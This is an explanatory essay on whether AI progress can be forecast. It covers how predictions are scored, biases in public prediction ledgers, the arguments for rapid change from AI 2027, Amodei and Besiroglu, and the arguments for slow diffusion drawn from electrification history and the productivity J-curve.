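# Can AI progress be anticipated? The dispute over how visibly it will arrive, and the record of past forecasts

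## What is predicted, and how a prediction is scored

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and how much their use will change work and output. Researchers, company executives, economists and amateurs on forecasting websites all make these predictions, and they disagree widely. Some expect AI to change the world so fast that nobody could overlook it, while others expect it to spread as electricity did, through an economy that needs decades to adjust. The deadlines for many earlier predictions have passed, so anyone can now check them.

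AI systems have often improved faster than forecasters expected, but national economic statistics have moved little. In 2020, when researchers published MMLU, a deliberately hard exam in 57 subjects, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. By 2023 its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to human experts. These figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June 2026, found fast-growing use of AI but only small effects on jobs and aggregate productivity.

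There are exceptions on both counts. Productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster than usual, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems perform much worse on real research work inside AI companies than the trend forecasts imply. Still, the overall mismatch is real, and a good part of it exists because forecasters predicted different things.

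### Capability, adoption, economic effect, attention

A forecast about AI can have any of four objects:

- Capability is what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems.
- Adoption is how many people and firms use the system, and how heavily. Economists call its spread diffusion.
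- Economic effect is the change in output, productivity, employment or wages that this use causes.
- Public attention is how far people outside the field notice any of it.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment and the transformation of society. They point out that a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.) Their scheme omits attention, which should be included because it can come well before the economic effect or well after the capability.

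Machine translation shows how far the four can diverge. According to Google's *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), the company offered translation between English and eight other languages to the public as early as 2001. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached parity with human translators on a series of test sentences that the company had picked. So adoption began long before anyone claimed parity. A 2012 prediction that machines would match people on such a test within ten years would have been right, at least by Microsoft's account.

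Suppose the same person had added that translators would therefore start losing their jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 63,600 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2012 and 68,200 in 2016, so that part of the prediction was failing by then. The Bureau's own forecast was failing too, because it had predicted too much growth. According to Circuit Magazine, a translators' periodical, the Bureau had projected 46 percent growth between 2012 and 2022, which implies about 92,900 jobs. A later projection, quoted on a University of Illinois translation blog, put growth at 29 percent by 2024. By January 2018 the Bureau expected 18 percent over the decade to 2026, or 80,300 jobs, fewer than it had once expected for 2022. These counts don't show whether machines caused the shortfall. Attention followed the announcement more than the labour market. *US predicts strong future for business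 translation* (Tirosh, 2018), an article for the translation company Tomedes, describes particular worry about the profession after Microsoft's claim, at a time when the official job count had been rising.

### Predictable, gradual, noticeable

People who argue about the pace of AI often treat three claims as one: that the change can be predicted, that it is gradual, and that people will notice it. None of these implies another. A solar eclipse can be predicted to the second but isn't gradual. The plates of the earth's crust move predictably and gradually, a few centimetres a year, and nobody notices without instruments. The earthquakes that follow are sudden and noticeable to everyone, but no one can predict their dates. Pronunciation changes gradually, in directions that linguists can't forecast.

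The word "gradual" is also ambiguous when applied to the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by giving the systems a large set of tasks that people have also done and rating each task's difficulty by how long the people took. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original plot. Steady doubling involves no jumps, but a forecaster who expects it can still be badly wrong about the horizon's future length, which depends heavily on the doubling time. Doubling every four months for three years multiplies the horizon by 512, which would turn one hour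 into about thirteen working weeks. With the doubling time of seven months that Sarma and colleagues cite for the period since 2019, the horizon grows only about 35-fold in three years.

The number also depends on the tasks in the set. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Writing for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurement is becoming more difficult.

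Progress can also speed up without outsiders seeing it. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI in the research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report on the study, notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, a serious limitation that leaves the public to take a lot on trust. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems), adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He also thinks one could argue from released models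 alone that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. If METR's estimate holds, well-placed observers did not predict the acceleration, and people outside the company could hardly have seen it.

AI can have economic effects that productivity statistics miss. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don't believe the productivity numbers about AI* argues that free services hardly register in these statistics, because the statistics count the labour that goes into them but record no sales. It is unclear how much of AI's effect is missed this way.

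### Two ways to score a probability

Scoring begins with resolution, which means settling a forecasting question by criteria that its author wrote down beforehand. "Will an AI system score above 90 percent on MMLU before 1 January 2025?" can be resolved, but "Will AI transform medicine?" cannot, because it doesn't specify what would count as transforming medicine.

A careful forecaster answers with a probability, p. The Brier score is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which is (p − 1)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so Brier scores from different sources may not be directly comparable. The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and lower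 is again better.

Take an event to which one forecaster gave 5 percent and another 25 percent.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

If the event happens, the forecaster who said 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of 3.0, while the one who said 25 percent gets 0.56 and 1.4. A newspaper would probably say that both were wrong, because both thought the event unlikely. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certainty more heavily when it is wrong. A forecast of 0.1 percent would get a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than the 0.90 for 5 percent, but its logarithmic score would be 6.9 instead of 3.0. A forecast of zero would get an infinite logarithmic score.

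Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is q, the Brier score of someone who answers p averages (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so moving the answer away from q in either direction worsens the average score. The second term reflects how uncertain the event was, and no forecaster can remove it. One event also proves little about who forecasts better. Over many similar questions, a forecaster who says 25 percent scores better than one who says 5 percent only if the true chance is above 15 percent, the midpoint, and a single occurrence can't establish that.

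Brier scores are therefore comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that, on mostly geopolitical questions, the professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website, scored 0.13 points better than someone who always answers 50 percent. In a study of sports betting, prediction markets beat that baseline by 0.04 points. The smaller gap does not necessarily mean the sports forecasters were worse, because leagues work hard to keep matches uncertain.

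### Calibration, and errors in years

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and so on. Calibration doesn't measure how well she tells likely events from unlikely ones. A person who gives every question the average rate is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of no use. Judging calibration also takes many questions. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to each of ten unrelated events, two or more will happen about a quarter of the time even if every probability is exactly right.

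A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. It is unclear how far that skill carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions may not be on long-term, vague ones, and that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival, since it hasn't happened yet. They see no empirical basis for giving more weight to either a superforecaster's skill or an AI researcher's knowledge.

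Many AI forecasts give a date, so it makes sense to measure their error in years. If a group's median forecast for a milestone is 2030 (half its members name an earlier date, half a later one) and the milestone comes in 2026, the forecast was four years too late. A yes-or-no score loses this information, because it treats an event that comes a month after the deadline the same as one that never comes. In 2018 the annual State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. Its team marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Calling the prediction three years early seems fairer to me than calling it wrong, though anyone who had acted on the original date would still have been too early. When a predicted event is overdue, we know only the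 minimum error, which grows every year.

### What makes a scorecard unfair

Several websites now keep public records of AI predictions. One of them, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), listed eleven predictions in its issue of 4 September 2026. Five had settled and one of those was a hit, so the headline figure was 20 percent. That figure does not measure how accurate AI forecasts are.

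By its own description, the site logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". Loud predictions tend to be bold and have short deadlines, and such predictions fail more often than cautious estimates that few people repeat. Lists assembled from memory are even more biased toward failures, because people remember the predictions that failed famously. Even if the five settled cases were a random sample, one hit in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

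Counting only settled predictions also biases the score in a less obvious way. The four misses had deadlines in 2021 and 2025, while six longer-dated predictions, three of them marked as on track, are not counted. A prediction that something will happen by 2029 can be proved right at any time before then, but it can't be proved wrong until 2029. The reverse is true of a prediction that something will not happen before 2035. An interim score therefore depends heavily on which kind of deadline each forecaster chose.

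Vague wording also makes predictions hard to score. Two of the misses are "AI writes 90% of code" and "AI agents join the workforce in 2025". The first doesn't specify whose code, and it is unclear whether one agent doing paid work at one firm would count as joining the workforce. A strict grader and a generous one could reach opposite verdicts in good faith. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology*, from a project at a Mexican university, requires a probability, an exact date and a criterion that the predictor fixes in advance. This would prevent most such disputes, but few public figures state their predictions that way.

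The ledger's entry on Geoffrey Hinton grades a different prediction from the one he made. In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than they did. This combined a prediction about capability with career advice, and the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the two. The ledger treats it as a prediction that AI would displace radiologists by about 2021, and grades it by headcount. It failed that test, since the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. But Knowable Magazine credits Hinton with being right that AI would match or exceed radiologists' performance, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Fortune* that he allowed up to ten years, which moves the deadline to 2026. The advice was bad, but the capability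 forecast should be tested separately, by comparing how well AI and radiologists read images. The main measurement the ledger displays is a projection that the supply of radiologists will grow 25.7 percent by 2055, so it is partly grading one forecast with another.

The State of AI Report offers a larger and more systematic record, though not necessarily a more independent one, since it grades its own predictions. It has graded 69 since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 48 percent if only full hits count. That is more than double the ledger's rate, but the two records cover different selections of claims. The report gives a reason for each verdict and points out that many of its predictions concerned unusual events, for which a coin flip is the wrong comparison.

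But the 69 predictions come from one team with one general view of where AI is going, and if that view is wrong, many of them will fail together. A claim that an executive repeats in ten interviews has the same problem. As a rough statistical correction, n predictions whose outcomes have an average correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Nobody has measured r for these predictions, but even if it were 0.1, the 69 would count as about nine independent predictions.

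## The case that the change will be hard to ignore

People who expect AI to change the world too fast for anyone to overlook can grant that the economy looks fairly normal so far. They don't find this reassuring, for three reasons. Exponential growth looks negligible until late. AI that replaces workers could spread faster than a tool that workers have to learn. And AI that helps with AI research could speed up progress itself.

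The most detailed version of this view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, the company's systems are much better than the best people at every cognitive task by December 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the team wrote the scenario as a best guess that others could later check. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a related case in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", dated 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that his company is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but an aim can't be scored as a forecast. Benjamin Todd, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in March 2025 that there was a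 significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that his own forecasts were mostly too slow.

### Exponential growth gives little warning

Suppose an AI system can manage tasks that take a skilled person one minute, and the length of task it can manage doubles every four months. A 40-hour working week is 2,400 minutes, so reaching week-long tasks would take about 11.2 doublings (log₂ 2,400). At four months each, that is about 45 months.

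| Time left until week-long tasks | Longest task the system can manage |
|---|---|
| 45 months | 1 minute |
| 36 months | 5 minutes |
| 24 months | 38 minutes |
| 12 months | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 20 hours |
| 0 | 40 hours |

A year before a system can take on week-long projects, a manager who wants to hand them over would find that it can't finish a single day's work. If she forecast by adding the past year's gain of about four and a half hours, she would expect it to handle tasks of a little over nine hours a year later, but the correct figure is 40 hours. Half of the total increase in hours comes in the last four months.

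Todd made a version of this mistake with benchmark scores. He says he didn't fully appreciate that if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to one from 10 to 20 percent, not 10 to 12. This only holds at low scores, since a score of 60 percent can't double. Amodei thinks the public misreads the trend in both directions, becoming convinced every few months that AI has hit a wall or that some breakthrough changes everything. He describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive capability behind these swings, in a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*.

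Doubling every seven months gives more warning, because the same growth takes about six and a half years and the system can already manage tasks of about twelve hours a year before the end. The expected change also depends on the doubling continuing. If it stops when tasks reach an hour, most of that change never comes, and an observer in the early stages could not have known this, because growth that is about to slow can look the same as growth that will continue. A lack of visible change today is therefore weak evidence against rapid change, but it isn't evidence for it either.

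Another, less obvious assumption is that AI becomes useful all at once when it reaches tasks of a certain length. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly reject this themselves, pointing out that people can usually split a day's work into smaller pieces, so a system with a short attention span is still useful under careful management. If most work can be split like that, the effects should build up over the whole 45 months and people should notice them earlier. But unreliability might delay the visible change until some time after the table reaches 40 hours, because a system that completes week-long tasks half the time still needs somebody to check every one.

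### Substitutes can spread faster than tools

Economists distinguish between complements, which make a worker more productive, and substitutes, which do the work instead. Photo-editing software is a complement to an illustrator. She has to learn it and work out which parts of her job it improves, and her clients may have to change how they commission pictures. This can take years and is hard to speed up. An image generator that produces an acceptable picture by itself is a substitute, and a magazine can start using it immediately, without any illustrator learning anything.

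People who expect rapid change think that AI will go from helping with most office work to doing it. Much of the delay with earlier technologies came from the time people needed to adapt machines and workplaces to each other. A sufficiently capable AI system could do much of this itself. Like a new employee, it could read the company's documents, connect to the databases, rewrite the procedures and ask a colleague when something is unclear. Firms take on new employees all the time without redesigning themselves. If AI can cheaply supply the skilled labor needed to fit it into a firm, the adjustment might take months or a few years instead of decades.

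Substitution also weakens the common reassurance that people will move to new kinds of work, as they did when machines took over old kinds in the past. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* describes Amodei's subject as systems that can rival or exceed human intellectual labour across domains. Such systems could do many of the new jobs too. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Workers who lost their jobs to such a country could not count on being better than its people at their next jobs.

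But all of this assumes that AI can do nearly all of a job, and the conclusion is surprisingly sensitive to how much is left over. The economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated this in spring 2023, in a conversation they published as *The Great Inflection*. Clancy uses a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which inventing new technology requires many different tasks and none can be skipped. If machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly, the other half still takes as long as before, so invention doesn't speed up. If the displaced workers retrain and move to the remaining tasks, those tasks have twice the workforce and take half the time.

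If machines do a share s of the tasks instantly and everyone works on the rest, progress speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), so the gains are modest at first and much larger for the last few tasks. Automating 50 percent of tasks doubles the speed, 75 percent quadruples it, 90 percent gives a factor of 10 and 99 percent a factor of 100.

Clancy thinks the 20th century fits this model. If people automate 1 percent of tasks each year, which frees labour for the rest, but each remaining task also gets 1 percent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at a steady 2 percent. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, yet growth per person in the United States stayed near 2 percent for more than a century. He thinks growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster than it has ever been or covers every task.

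Besiroglu's main answer is that the assembly line is too strict a comparison. In most production, a large increase in one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. He estimates that if AI could do 75 percent of all tasks, the economy might need ten times as many "digital workers" to match the effect of doubling every human input, and he expects their number to grow by at least that much. Even if AI could never do the other 25 percent, he thinks output could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, while Clancy's strict version allows a factor of four. So a large part of their disagreement is about how easily abundant automated work can compensate for the work that only people can do, which nobody has measured for AI of this kind.

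Besiroglu also argues that earlier automation didn't speed up growth because each machine covered only a small part of production and firms had to make expensive changes around it. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and investors can multiply it by buying more chips. He says that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade, a 100-million-fold increase. (Doubling every six months for ten years gives about a million-fold increase, so one of these figures is wrong, but either increase is very large.) I find his explanation plausible for a system that can do everything a person can, but less persuasive for one that does most of a job but not the awkward parts, which looks much more like the machines in Clancy's history.

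If bottlenecks do hold back the effects of AI, the eventual change could be more abrupt. In the simple formula, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the speed-up from 10-fold to 100-fold. Besiroglu makes the same point about growth, arguing that automating the last difficult tasks suddenly releases the productivity they had held back.

The comparison with new employees also has weaknesses. Even a brilliant recruit needs time to learn how a firm works and to earn enough trust to run an important part of it. Someone who moves to a new country may find casual work within weeks, but will rarely be running a bank's trading desk by then. A law that requires a person to sign off medical prescriptions would still apply however capable AI became. AI would therefore replace workers quickly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, and much more slowly where someone has to answer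 for them.

### AI research could speed itself up

A steady four-month doubling would already be fast, and the doubling time might shrink if AI systems take over some of the work of improving AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026, in another passage that Lockwood quotes, that this feedback loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from AI autonomously building its successor.

*AI 2027* measures how much AI speeds up AI research with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and about 50 in September.

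The overall speed-up is smaller than these figures, because better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario. The rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its normal rate. With a multiplier of m, total progress is roughly (m + 1)/2 times as fast as normal. A multiplier of 1.5 makes total progress only a quarter faster, while a multiplier of 10 makes it about five times as fast. If the time horizon kept pace with that fivefold speed-up, a four-month doubling time would fall to about three and a half weeks.

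The scenario also includes bottlenecks inside the laboratory. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs AI coders equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. They make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns.

With the same staff and computers, AI's help with research keeps accelerating progress only if each advance speeds researchers up by more than the next one gets harder. Suppose the next doubling of capability takes four months and makes researchers f times as fast, but the doubling after that takes h times as much work because the easier ideas have been used up. That second doubling takes 4h/f months. If AI makes researchers 25 percent faster each time and the work gets no harder, successive doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2 months, and the whole infinite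 series fits into 20 months. Capability can't double infinitely many times, so something else would have to stop the acceleration, but a great deal could happen first. If the work gets 50 percent harder each time, the same help from AI gives doublings of 4, 4.8 and 5.8 months, so progress slows.

For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to help researchers by more than the research is getting harder. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace is consistent with a growing feedback loop, but a single speed-up can't show whether each further doubling will be quicker than the last.

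AI that speeds up AI research can have very large effects even if physical limits soon end the feedback. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year, and that AI then makes research 100 times faster. The cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before the improvements ran out. Even so, training would become 32 to about 1,000 times cheaper within weeks.

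The authors trust this part of their forecast least. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027 they added the effects of AI-assisted research, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story. Zvi, who considers the risks very serious, gave less than a 10 percent chance that AI of the kind Amodei describes would arrive by the end of 2027. He also criticises Amodei for treating the "country of geniuses" as if it would stay at one level, because Zvi expects it to go straight on to improving itself.

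The research argument and the substitution argument both depend on AI becoming capable enough to work without a person beside it. If the exponential growth ends before then, both arguments become much weaker. But if AI becomes able to replace researchers, the old trend would no longer have to continue by itself, because AI would be helping to drive it.

### Noticeable change and explosive growth

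People often use "transformative AI" for two different expectations. One is that everyone will see the effects within a few years, perhaps as lost jobs or a political crisis. The other is explosive economic growth, which Besiroglu defines as at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Growth per person was about 2 percent a year in the 20th century, so this means about 20 percent. At that rate, income would double in less than four years instead of 35, and ten years would bring as much growth as about 90 years at the old rate.

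Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent, though he thought widespread AI would very likely raise growth somewhat. Neither predicted an imminent boom, and Besiroglu expected automation to be concentrated around mid-century. He put the chance of AI matching people in generality and capability this century at about 80 percent.

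Amodei made his best-known economic prediction in May 2025, when he told Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Unemployment that high would be impossible to overlook even without explosive growth, whether the economy grew at 2 percent or shrank.

Todd expected rapid gains in capability and a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect rapid capability gains, disruption and an economic boom, all soon. Evidence against their dates would barely affect Besiroglu's position.

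### What should be visible, and by when

*AI 2027* gives the most specific dates. It also keeps a good deal of the progress secret, because OpenBrain stops releasing its best systems.

| Date in the scenario | What the public would see | What insiders would know |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Stock market up 30% over the year; turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers; a 10,000-person protest in Washington; AI taking 2.5% of US power capacity | OpenBrain is using AI to speed up its own research |
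| March 2027 | Little that is new | A system that does the best human coder's job, faster and cheaply |
| July 2027 | A cheap AI worker on general release; almost no hiring of new programmers; 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend | Algorithmic progress at ten times its normal pace or more |
| October 2027 | A leak to the press about a dangerous system; 20% of Americans call AI the most important problem | AI is better at AI research than any person |

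Even in this very fast scenario, most academics, politicians and journalists underestimate the pace of progress in May 2027. The public first sees this progress clearly in July, four months after the company automates coding. An uneventful spring in 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast, but if the autumn were uneventful, the published dates would clearly have been wrong.

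*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where the race continues, GDP is "ballooning" by the end of 2027 and grows at a "stratospheric" rate in 2028, while AI takes people's jobs. The scenario doesn't give a growth rate for either word. Besiroglu's 20 percent would be a reasonable test for "stratospheric", but the scorer, not the authors, would have chosen it.

The authors later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail, someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think AGI will probably come after it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder alone, three years later than in the story. He said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.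 It would be unfair to grade the scenario as though all five authors had given better than even odds to every date in it, even though the title may give that impression.

Amodei is clearer about dates than about probabilities. His prediction about jobs runs to May 2030, but he said only that it "could" happen, which might mean a 10 percent chance or a 70 percent one. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by May 2026 Amodei was changing his account of what AI would do to jobs, so anyone scoring the prediction should keep the 2025 wording separate from his later statements. He also said that powerful AI could be one to two years away, meaning January 2027 to January 2028, but he added that it might be considerably further off, so no outcome could prove the statement wrong.

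According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, or by spring 2030 counting from April 2025. Todd's forecast is more modest but more useful. He expects AI to assist with 12 percent of work tasks by 2027, up from 5.7 percent at the end of 2025. That would roughly double AI's role in everyday work, and it could easily happen without anyone calling it a transformation.

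## The case that the change is arriving slowly

Someone can expect AI to keep improving quickly and still expect the economy to change slowly. In 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania argued that people who predicted much better AI have clearly been right, but that predicting a transformed world is a separate claim. He thinks the accuracy of the capability forecasts makes the lack of economic growth and job losses more puzzling, because systems that should have caused both now exist.

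The best-known answer to his puzzle is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, though they don't expect its capabilities to stall. The essay gained new admirers after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor told these new admirers that they might have misunderstood it, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. By the same logic, an impressive new model isn't evidence against their view, because only adoption and economic effects can test it.

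### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising a firm.

Before a law firm can use a language model that can summarise contracts, someone has to build a program that finds the right documents and keeps each client's files separate. A partner then has to decide to buy the program. The firm still has to settle who is responsible for a missed clause and how to charge clients when the work takes minutes instead of hours, and a better model helps very little with billing.

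Each stage also depends on lessons from the later ones, and people often learn these slowly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, but it took more than two decades because companies had to test each version on real roads and couldn't safely expand until it worked. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay extends this argument to ordinary offices, where much of what employees know isn't written down. An AI system may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even each firm.

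Testing in advance doesn't remove the problem. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting that a doctor had already spotted the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning for decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute this largely to safety. That may overstate the support for their theory, since simple methods often do nearly as well on small tables of data, and an institution that keeps them isn't necessarily lagging.

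In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan points out that researchers measure each stage differently. They use benchmarks for models, trials with working professionals for products, surveys for adoption, and economic statistics for the eventual effects. People who follow benchmarks and people who follow GDP can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI even when both read their data correctly.

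### Electrification and the Solow paradox

The historical argument starts with earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy and lead to further inventions. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steamships and locomotives followed about a century later, after engineers had made engines smoother, lighter and more efficient. Railways then increased the demand for horses, which still had to carry goods between the station and the farm.

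The economic historian Paul David traced a similar delay for electricity in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central generating stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. The motors' share of factory power reached about half around 1920. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David linked roughly half of that increase to electric motors.

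Factory owners gained little from electricity at first because they kept factories designed for steam. In those factories, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of production, put them in cheap single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked. Workers also had more autonomy in the new layout, so firms had to hire and train them differently.

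David was responding to the Solow paradox, named for the economist Robert Solow, who wrote in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about electric dynamos. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but it slowed again about a decade later. The delay before the pickup was about 40 years counting from the first business computers, but less than 20 counting from the first popular personal computers.

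The economist Robin Hanson applies this history to AI in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on Overcoming Bias (economists also use "GPT" to mean general-purpose technology). He worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993 and says he gullibly believed the hype then. He argues that steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades because firms had to reorganise their work and invest in whatever else the new technology needed, and he is fairly confident that AI will follow the same pattern. He recommends watching economic growth and the share of people in work, and says he doesn't need to follow the technical details closely.

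That last claim is hard to accept in full. Hanson's argument would lead to the same conclusion about a modest office tool as about a machine that could do any job, including reorganising the firm. Some causes of the earlier delays also don't apply to AI. Firms don't have to replace their buildings to use a chatbot, and data centres and fast internet connections already exist. But firms still have to reorganise work, which is what held back the largest gains in the factories.

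### Investment that looks like failure

Reorganisation can also make productivity look worse before it gets better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021).

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. When the firm adopts AI, ten of them spend a year redesigning how everyone works, and output falls to 90. The redesign is a valuable asset, but national statisticians don't usually count it as output, so productivity appears to have fallen by 10 percent. If the 100 employees later produce 120 units, measured productivity jumps by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2 units each, although the firm is only a fifth more productive than at the start. On a graph, the dip and recovery form a J.

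The hidden investment can be large. For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting it would have made US total factor productivity (output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain) 15.9 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

The J-curve means that weak productivity figures are compatible with large gains later, but they are equally compatible with firms wasting their money. A redesign that fails also takes people away from production, so it looks the same in the statistics as a successful one until productivity either recovers or doesn't. The J-curve also doesn't explain weak productivity in a firm that bought some chatbot subscriptions and changed nothing else, because that firm has made hardly any hidden investment.

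### Weak links

Even a well-organised firm may gain less from AI than the technology's abilities suggest, because the work that AI can't do still takes time. The economist Charles Jones calls such work a weak link. Clancy's formula for research, 1 / (1 − s), also gives a firm's new output per hour as a multiple of the old, where s is the share of working time that AI frees. If that share is half and the rest of the work is unchanged, output per hour doubles.

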